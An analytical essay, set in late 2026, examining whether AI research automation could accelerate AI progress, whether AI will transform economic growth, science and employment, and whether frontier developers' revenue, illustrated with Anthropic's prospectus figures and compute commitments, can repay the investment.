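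Automation could cause a large jump in AI progress even if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. At roughly 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, that would equal the output of 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. Progress might speed up enormously at first, then slow as the problems got harder. Policymakers might see little practical difference between this and a lasting acceleration, since several years' worth of progress could arrive before the slowdown.

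### Would the new researchers have enough compute?

The arithmetic above leaves out experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, most of the added researchers may spend their time waiting to run experiments.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily a laboratory can make up for a shortage of compute with more labour. Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, and a laboratory gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips. If σ is 2.58, its effective research effort rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5, the effort at most doubles, however many researchers it adds. If σ is zero, the effort doesn't rise at all.

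In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests one can replace the other.

They did, and the first estimate of σ was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, rather than just raw compute. Those models were growing so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as the price of compute fell. On this assumption, σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the assumption, the same data therefore imply either that AI researchers could almost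 fully make up for a lack of chips or that they would be useless without more chips.

The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. Cunningham and colleagues report a later estimate by Epoch AI that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and experiments took 90%. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would be little affected, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was constant.

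The main dispute is whether small experiments reliably predict results in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that scaling laws already let developers extrapolate from very small runs, and more research might improve these predictions. But the transformer's advantage grows with compute, so a small test can miss an idea that matters at the frontier. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models by the same proportion.

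AI systems that do research could also get more from scarce compute by choosing better experiments, but the evidence that they have the judgement to do this is weaker than the evidence for their other research skills. If AI turns out to be good at running experiments but mediocre at choosing them, the shortage of chips will matter much more.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI must help with research for AI progress to keep accelerating on its own. They multiply the return to research effort (which they estimate at about 1), the response of AI ability to better algorithms (about 6.5 on a scale based on Epoch's capabilities index), and the gain in research effort from a small rise in ability. The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, which requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude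 Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so researchers would have to get about 15% more done with it.

The best figure the authors could find was a compounding productivity gain of about 9% for each point the score rises. It assumes that Anthropic's staff went from no benefit to being four times as productive between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, while the score rose by 16 points. The authors think the fourfold claim is probably too high.

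That calculation can't rule out acceleration, as they acknowledge. If the return to research is 1.9, the highest central estimate in Ho and Whitfill's work, the threshold falls from 15% to 8%, which is below the estimated gain. The gain per point is probably also rising. Anthropic's staff told METR that the newest internal model had raised their productivity gain from about six times with Mythos 5 to 12. The 2025 trial is a good reason not to take these figures at face value. If they are accurate, the gain per point would meet the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored no more than about five points higher than Mythos 5.

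Ramez Naam disputes an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that higher scores mean more useful research. In September 2026 he asked where the "intelligence explosion" was and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But in OpenAI's later figures, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. His claim that the gap between benchmarks and real research is widening is stronger. If each new point on an index brings less real research than the last, the feedback loop weakens as scores rise.

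Partial automation of AI research also has limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that let a company run more AI researchers from those that let AI take over tasks only people could do before. In its model the tasks complement each other, so extra AI researchers are of limited use while an essential part of the work still needs a person. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem with algorithms. If two necessary steps each take half the compute and AI cuts one step's share to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other step, so a temporary "growth spurt" is more likely than a steady explosion. They also think AI could get much better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at the work most of the economy pays for.

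An acceleration like the one METR found can't by itself settle whether AI will speed up its own development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a measure like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. A laboratory can pass 1 before anyone notices progress speeding up, or advance quickly for years without passing it.

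The companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, and which technical advances AI produced. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not say how large the share was. An even easier step would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

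## Will AI transform growth, science and work?

AI leaders who predict an economic transformation usually mean much faster growth, decades of scientific progress in a few years, or the rapid loss of office jobs. Any of these could happen without the others. Employers could replace clerks with software that is only slightly cheaper, which would eliminate many jobs but add little to growth. A cure for Alzheimer's would change millions of lives but might barely affect GDP.

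### Where the predictions come from

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that his earlier essay suggested sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year might be possible. That essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is more cautious, giving 20% only for developing countries and as a "dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He notes that several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. But they were catching up with richer countries, and a country that already uses the best technology can't grow by copying others.

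American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) shows in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years. At 10% it would double every seven years, and at 20% in under four.

In the 2024 essay, Amodei also expects biology and medicine to advance as much in the first five to 10 years after powerful AI exists as they otherwise would in the next 50 to 100. In May 2025, he told Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

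Other leaders put more weight on abundance. Sam Altman has written that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable, and Mark Zuckerberg's comparison with the agricultural revolution is similarly hopeful. Amodei expects both abundance and disruption. He described to Axios a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. Two researchers at his company foresaw a "pretty terrible decade" if AI automates office work before robots can do physical work, according to Nolan (2025).

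### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published that year, he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. His method multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the cost it saves on that work:

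0.046 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates how much AI will raise productivity over ten years by multiplying three numbers. The first is the share of tasks that AI takes on, about 4.6%, which assumes that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that automation would be profitable in 23% of those. The second is the average saving in labour on those tasks, 27%. The third is labour's share of costs, because saving labour doesn't reduce other costs, such as office space. The product is about 0.7% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

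Most of these inputs are old. The 20% comes from 2023 ratings of which tasks language models could speed up. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which is not what most companies use AI for now. The 27% averages two experiments, one on short writing tasks with an early ChatGPT and the other on customer support with an assistant built on GPT-3. The models that companies use in 2026 are far better than either. Hardly anyone disputes labour's share.

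Economists who use the same method with different inputs get very different answers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a *year*, about ten times Acemoglu's. If AI affected 40% of tasks and halved the labour they need, the formula would give a gain of about 11% over the decade, or 1% a year.

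That would be a large gain by historical standards, but it is far below Amodei's 10%. No plausible inputs would produce 10%, because the formula covers only savings on existing work. It leaves out new products and faster research, which Acemoglu doesn't expect to matter much within ten years. People who expect explosive growth consider that omission more important than any of the three numbers.

Acemoglu also distinguishes easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. He thinks AI will learn the hard ones slowly because nobody can easily tell it what a good result looks like. The University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI steadily becoming able to do harder tasks. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites AI's success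 in medical and bar exams as evidence for Korinek's view. But exams have answer keys, so they are easy tasks in Acemoglu's sense even if people find them hard.

### Weak links

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give a more general reason to doubt that growth will explode soon. They start from the premise that the tasks in an economy complement one another. A faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and better engines would not have saved it. Likewise, a factory with perfect accounting software still stops if a part doesn't arrive.

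In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, as it may be between AI researchers and chips. Take an elasticity of one half and an economy with two kinds of task, each making up half of production. Output is then

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

A and B are the amounts of each kind of task, and both start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI multiplies A by ten, output rises to 1.82. If AI multiplies A by a hundred, output rises to 1.98. Even if A becomes unlimited, output can't go above 2 while B stays at 1.

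The limit rises steeply as AI takes over more of the work:

| Share of production that becomes free | Maximum output, compared with the start | Average yearly growth if this takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 75% | 4 times | 7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% |

Going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by as much as the first 90% did. These limits are somewhat too strict because they hold the remaining work fixed. If labour were the only input and everyone in the free half of the economy moved to the other half, B would double and output would quadruple.

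The argument explains why American growth stayed at about 2% a year even as computers became far more powerful. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that the computer on an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Computing became so cheap that it remained a small part of the economy, and people still had to decide what to compute.

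Automation did matter, though. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. The gain comes from handing more tasks to machines, which improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do. The 87% figure is less certain than it looks, because the economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

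They then used the model to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite in the model around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. That is within Amodei's range, so a weak-link economist and an AI executive can agree about the economy's direction even if their timelines differ by a decade or more.

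### Can AI take over the remaining tasks?

One reply is that a bottleneck task holds back growth only while people have to do it. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones expects. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that stronger links between tasks delay most of the growth, but that automating the final tasks removes the last bottlenecks. The paper judges that slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, though it ranks this possibility among the more compelling objections.

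*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) identifies several features of the Jones and Tonetti model that may make it too pessimistic. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks together, whereas real companies would direct their research at whichever task was holding them up, because solving it would pay best. The model also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies bought chips. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

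Amodei says developers already measure where a model fails, collect tasks of that kind and train the next model on them, so most weaknesses disappear within months. His example is image generators that drew hands with too many fingers. That problem was relatively easy to fix because pictures of hands are cheap and plentiful. Examples of a nurse turning a frail patient are much harder to collect, and a mistake during practice could hurt someone.

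For physical work, he expects AI to speed up the design of robots and then control them. It may well do both, but someone still has to manufacture hundreds of millions of machines. Some tasks may also stay with people because the law requires a human signature or customers prefer a person. If robots lag well behind, the delay would make the decade terrible for office workers and also slow the growth that is supposed to compensate them.

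Jones thinks slow change can still be large. He expects AI to alter the world far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Why forecasts differ so much

AI Frontiers collected published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. If the American economy would otherwise grow 2% a year, it would be about 1.2 times its present size after ten years under the lowest forecast and 16 times under the highest.

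The article understates the gap between Acemoglu's 0.71% (from a slightly different version of his calculation) and Korinek's most extreme scenario of 18% by calling it "25-fold". Acemoglu's figure covers ten years and Korinek's covers one, so the annual difference is about 250-fold.

Much of the spread in growth forecasts comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI will be able to do and how quickly firms and institutions will let it do them. Acemoglu and Korinek disagree about the first. On the second, Goldman Sachs assumes that investors will pay for whatever works, and expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. The OECD's economists expect barely 0.5, because rules on licensing, liability and insurance change slowly. An AI system may read a scan better than a radiologist, but a hospital can't rely on it until someone settles who is liable when it misses a tumour.

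The remaining assumption, that AI can automate innovation, matters most for the highest forecasts. If AI made the economy 20% more productive over ten years and then stopped helping, annual growth would be about 1.8 percentage points higher during that decade and then return to normal. Electricity and computers worked roughly like this. To keep growth high, AI would have to keep producing new ideas faster than ideas become harder to find, in medicine, energy and manufacturing as well as in AI research.

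### Adoption and productivity so far

In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the sceptics were "winning on points", citing US Census Bureau data showing adoption below 10% in most sectors. Until late 2025, the bureau asked whether firms used AI to make goods or services. It then began asking whether they used it in any business function, so figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. On the older question, the share of firms using AI rose from under 4% in late 2023 to roughly 9% or 10% in late 2025.

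That is fast growth for a business technology. But the survey counts a bakery that drafts one advert with a chatbot the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department, so it is weak evidence of how much work has changed.

Software should show the effects of AI first, and activity there has grown much more than output. In 2025 Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, reported on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes but completed only 21% more tasks. Reviewing each change took 91% longer, and Faros found no clear improvement for companies as a whole. Review was the weak link, because AI wrote more code than people could check. Better agents may since have eased the problem by reviewing code themselves.

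National productivity figures are too noisy to settle whether AI will transform growth. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but by 1.9% over the full year to that quarter, close to the long-run average. Companies also often spend years reorganising before a new technology makes them more productive, so ordinary growth now is only weak evidence against faster growth later, though it is stronger evidence against the claim that the transformation has already happened.

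### Has AI taken office jobs?

Amodei's jobs forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still prove right, but its earliest date has passed without a crisis. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. About 10 million more people would have to be out of work for it to reach even 10%.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. Unemployment had not risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. McCrory also found no occupation in which Claude handles every task. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, though he says AI that automates innovation could change this.

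Amodei wrote in January that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. He called it a "general labor substitute for humans", meaning it would also be good at whatever new jobs people moved into. In May he sounded more hopeful, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he warned again that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

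Whether the 90% case saves jobs depends on how much more customers buy. If each worker produces ten times as much and the lower price leads people to buy ten times as much, employment stays the same. If they buy only five times as much, half the jobs disappear. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but so far their number and pay have risen because they do much more than read scans. Jones expects a worse outcome for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car does the whole job.

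The clearest warning sign is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, tracked employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, a large payroll company. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly automates tasks, and young workers' employment held up where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

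Critics point out that the decline started around the time ChatGPT appeared, before most companies could have reorganised around it. Interest rates were rising, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford team compared workers within the same firm, which rules out a general hiring freeze as the explanation, but not a slump in demand for junior programmers in particular. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, looked at national survey data in 2025 and found no sign that AI was raising unemployment among exposed workers.

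These findings conflict less than they seem to. Government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't count towards any occupation's unemployment figures. If companies are hiring fewer beginners but keeping their existing staff, the change would largely not show up in McCrory's measure. He did notice weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs.

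Employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025, according to the Miami Herald. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 20 million people American employers lay off or dismiss each year. Some employers may also prefer blaming AI to admitting that business is bad.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei supports his slogan of a "compressed 21st century" with a more careful argument about how biology advances. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. The discoveries also tend to come long after they could have been made. Scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that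 millions of brilliant AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because he accepts that cells grow at their own speed and that some experiments have to follow others. Weak links limit the speedup here too. If a new drug takes four years of thought and design and six years of experiments and trials, instant thinking shortens the project only from ten years to six. Most of the tenfold gain has to come from running many more projects at once, which takes many more laboratories.

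Clinical trials are the weakest part of the argument. Amodei says they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and doubling a drug's benefit does cut the number of patients a trial needs to about a quarter. He cites the Covid vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months. But Covid was spreading so fast that researchers could tell within weeks whether a vaccine worked. They couldn't tell that quickly whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds, however good the drug was, unless they found an early sign of the disease that they could reliably measure in its place. Amodei acknowledges this problem for ageing, where he thinks people might double the human lifespan within the decade his forecast covers without yet knowing it.

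For now, AI's scientific successes depend heavily on people. In February 2025, Google announced an "AI co-scientist" built on its Gemini models. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside virus shells reach so many species. His team had worked on this for years and had not published its answer. Within two days, the system's top suggestion matched the team's answer that the DNA uses tails from different viruses to get into different hosts.

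News reports said the system had solved in days a problem that took scientists a decade. *New Scientist* then pointed out that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team, which described how the DNA steals virus tails. Penadés said that all the pieces were already in print and that the system had put them together. People had noticed the puzzle, asked the question, published the main clue and done the experiments that confirmed the answer. The system was still useful, because a good hypothesis on the first day could have saved the team years of false starts. But it did much less than Amodei's "virtual biologist", which would also choose the question and direct the experiments.

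Broader measures of science haven't shifted either. AI Frontiers finds that patents per researcher haven't risen and the time it takes to approve a drug hasn't shortened. Most drugs approved in 2026 began development about a decade earlier, so approvals couldn't show an effect yet. A better early test, which the article also proposes, is whether scientific output starts to grow with the computing power laboratories use rather than with the number of scientists they employ.

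## Will revenue repay the investment?

The seventh premise, that revenue will repay the investment, can fail even if all the technical premises hold. Jets made flying fast, safe and cheap, yet for most of their history airlines as a group have earned less than their cost of capital. AI companies could likewise sell a better product every year and never charge enough to repay their investors. Revenue could also arrive too late, such as in 2035 for a company whose bills fall due in 2029.

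### Altman's three claims

Sam Altman argued for continued investment in a February 2025 blog post, "Three Observations". He claimed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also claimed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which leads people to use much more of it. His third claim was that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

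If intelligence grows with the logarithm of spending, each equal step up can cost ten times as much as the last. If each step multiplies revenue by 20, revenue outgrows cost and every step is a better investment than the one before. If each step multiplies revenue by only five, a developer whose revenue is now twice its spending will break even after one step and, after two, earn half of what it spends. The argument therefore depends on Altman's claim about value, for which he offered no measurements.

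Falling prices benefit customers but can make it harder for investors to recover their money. If a customer needs only last year's level of ability, and its price has fallen tenfold, the developer has to sell that customer ten times as much of it to earn the same revenue. The value Altman described is value to society, and competition may pass most of it on to buyers.

As evidence, he cited a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. GPT-4o was only four to six times cheaper than GPT-4 at launch, according to OpenAI's list prices. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model.

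### Anthropic opens its books

Until autumn 2026, outsiders judged the finances of frontier developers mostly from leaks. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft share prospectus on 1 June and published it on 26 October. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports the annual results, and The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* covers an amended filing of 2 November that added the third quarter. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter figures.

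| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Headlines focused on a much larger number, the net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* attributes $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the investor can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 million on terms that entitle it to shares now worth $400 million. The company records a $300 million loss, although no cash has left its account. The cost is real for the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the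 company, but it grows as the company becomes more valuable. Of the remaining $8.3 billion, only $0.7 billion was an operating loss.

Anthropic's cash position looks much better. Mowshowitz puts its first-half cash flow at positive $3.9 billion. By the end of June, the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $7.33 billion in 2025, or about 160% of its revenue. In the first half of 2026 they cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue. For the first nine months, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute costs rose 329% from a year earlier, while revenue grew by about 1,200%. These figures fit Altman's claim about value, at least for one company over one year.

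Anthropic's third quarter was weaker. Revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47%, and compute costs were about 58% of revenue. The company also returned to an operating loss, but this included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.6-fold a year. It also makes the company's size hard to state, since revenue over the 12 months to September was about $35 billion, but third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. An analyst at GF Securities put the run rate at $81 billion by the end of October, according to MarketBeat's automatically generated note *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. Run rates extrapolate one good month to a whole year, so they overstate revenue whenever growth stops or customers leave.

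Anthropic's customers could cut back quickly because most of them pay for what they use. Usage-based sales accounted for $24.2 billion of the nine-month increase in revenue, compared with $6.5 billion from subscriptions, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The five largest customers provide about a quarter of revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell competing models, and their cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

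The prospectus also ties Anthropic's expected revenue to its technical assumptions. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. But *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the company also warned investors that this use of AI could make its models advance faster than its safety work. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* adds that Anthropic doesn't currently expect Claude to be able to design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. Shareholders are therefore paying partly for a capability that the company may decide not to use fully.

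### Ordering compute before the revenue exists

Anthropic's largest bet on continued scaling is its orders for compute. Bloomberg counted $417 billion in agreements signed since the end of 2025, and Mowshowitz's broader count came to roughly $800 billion. The total in the November amendment was $895.4 billion, including leases on equipment and data centres. That total excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on Google's chips and the more than $20 billion it expects to spend on AMD's, because those deals have no fixed dollar amount.

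According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic's largest spending commitments are about $161 billion to the chipmaker Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic has to make many of the payments even if it doesn't use the capacity.

About $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, which Anthropic could pay from the cash it already held. It expects to incur about another $378 billion by the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year. If it keeps spending 58% of revenue on compute, it will need about $200 billion of revenue a year to cover that, roughly three times its third-quarter rate. Revenue would reach that level in under nine months at the third quarter's pace of growth. Anthropic could therefore still cover these costs if growth slowed sharply, but not if it stopped for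 long.

Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it commits to spending before it knows what its revenue will be. Dario Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that if revenue grows "5x a year instead of 10x a year, then you go bankrupt". For example, a developer with $10 billion in revenue that expects ten times as much next year might order $60 billion of compute in advance and expect $15 billion in other costs. If revenue grew only fivefold, to $50 billion, it would fall $25 billion short of covering those costs.

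| Billions of dollars | Tenfold growth, as planned | Fivefold growth | Growth arrives a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Compute already ordered | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Other costs | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Profit or loss | +25 | −25 | −65 |

Fivefold growth would be exceptional in almost any other business, but here it turns a $25 billion profit into a $25 billion loss. Longer lead times make the error worse. After two years, revenue would be $1 trillion with tenfold annual growth and $250 billion with fivefold, so a developer that ordered compute for tenfold growth but grew only fivefold would have four times what it needed. It could use the surplus for training or rent it out, but the rental price would be low if other developers had made the same mistake.

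Ordering too little compute is also costly. A developer that plans for fivefold growth and gets tenfold has to turn customers away or buy more compute at short notice. In the third quarter, demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity, and it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices.

Fixed bills also make caution more expensive. At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to make sure its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. MarketBeat reports that he later moved the start of pretraining for the next frontier model from November to January. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the SpaceX contract alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all its capacity is running, which Anthropic expected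 in December. A short delay to training is affordable while customers keep paying for existing models, but a long delay would be much harder if rivals kept releasing better models.

### What investors have paid so far

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026. The offering eventually raised $93.5 billion, the most ever. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that another $26 billion came from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. The shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17, and fell below $83 on 24 November. By 3 December they were 45% above the offer price. Such swings are weak evidence of whether the business will repay its investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after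 record listing* notes that Facebook fell below its own offer price on its second day.

The valuation is more informative. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including shares owed to employees and others, or about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. If investors eventually value it like a mature company, at 25 times annual profit, it would need $60 billion in annual profit to be worth the offer price. At a 30% profit margin, that requires $200 billion in annual revenue. A good return for investors would require considerably more.

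OpenAI is in a weaker position. Greg Brockman said in November that he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*. A Wall Street Journal report of 4 December, republished by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, put its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. Axios, citing unnamed sources, had reported a figure near $70 billion in September, so either one report is wrong or the two figures measure different things.

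OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, which the Journal puts at 15 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 are less than seven times its annualised third-quarter revenue. OpenAI also loses far more money than Anthropic. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it has time to recover, but it recently cut the size of its funding round and accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

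Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when customers complained about several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's growth then stalled after a lacklustre launch of GPT-6.2. If customers switch this readily, the market could keep growing, but a ten-year contract could still be dangerous for any one developer.

### The sector's bill

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. Companies spread the cost of long-lived equipment over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. Over five years, $725 billion comes to $145 billion a year, which covers only the equipment and not electricity, staff or research.

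The revenue needed to repay the investment depends on how long the equipment lasts and how much of each dollar of sales remains after other costs. The table gives the annual revenue required.

| Useful life | 60% of revenue left for equipment | 40% left | 20% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $403 billion | $604 billion | $1,208 billion |
| 5 years | $242 billion | $363 billion | $725 billion |
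| 6 years | $201 billion | $302 billion | $604 billion |

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of overestimating how long their chips will last. He estimated that this would lead them to understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. New chips arrive roughly every year, but an old chip is still worth running as long as its output sells for more than its electricity costs. The rise in chip rental prices earlier in 2026 suggests that older chips were still earning well. That could change quickly if supply caught up with demand.

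The simple calculation overstates the annual cost in some ways. Part of the $725 billion pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud services and advertising systems, and buildings last much longer than chips. If 60% went on equipment with a five-year life and the rest on buildings with a 20-year life, depreciation would be about $102 billion a year. But $145 billion a year would only recover the original investment, and earning a 10% annual return as well would take about $191 billion a year. The calculation also covers only one year's spending by four companies. If they spent the same amount every year and all of it depreciated over five years, annual depreciation would reach $725 billion by the fifth year.

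Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of about $118 billion in autumn 2026. If both spent 58% of their revenue on compute, about $68 billion of it would go to the owners of the hardware, less than half of the $145 billion. Revenue from other AI products, including the cloud companies' own, covers some of the difference, but outsiders don't know how much. Revenue must grow much more for the investment to pay off, though not more than these two companies' revenue has grown recently.

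### Is it a bubble?

The bears' first worry is that prices will fall. GPT-6.2 Sol showed how quickly the price of an existing ability can drop, and open-weight models limit what any developer can charge for work those models can do. Anthropic itself warned that cheaper open-weight models could put pressure on prices. A developer can avoid that pressure only while customers want abilities the cheaper models lack, and it has to keep paying for new models to stay ahead.

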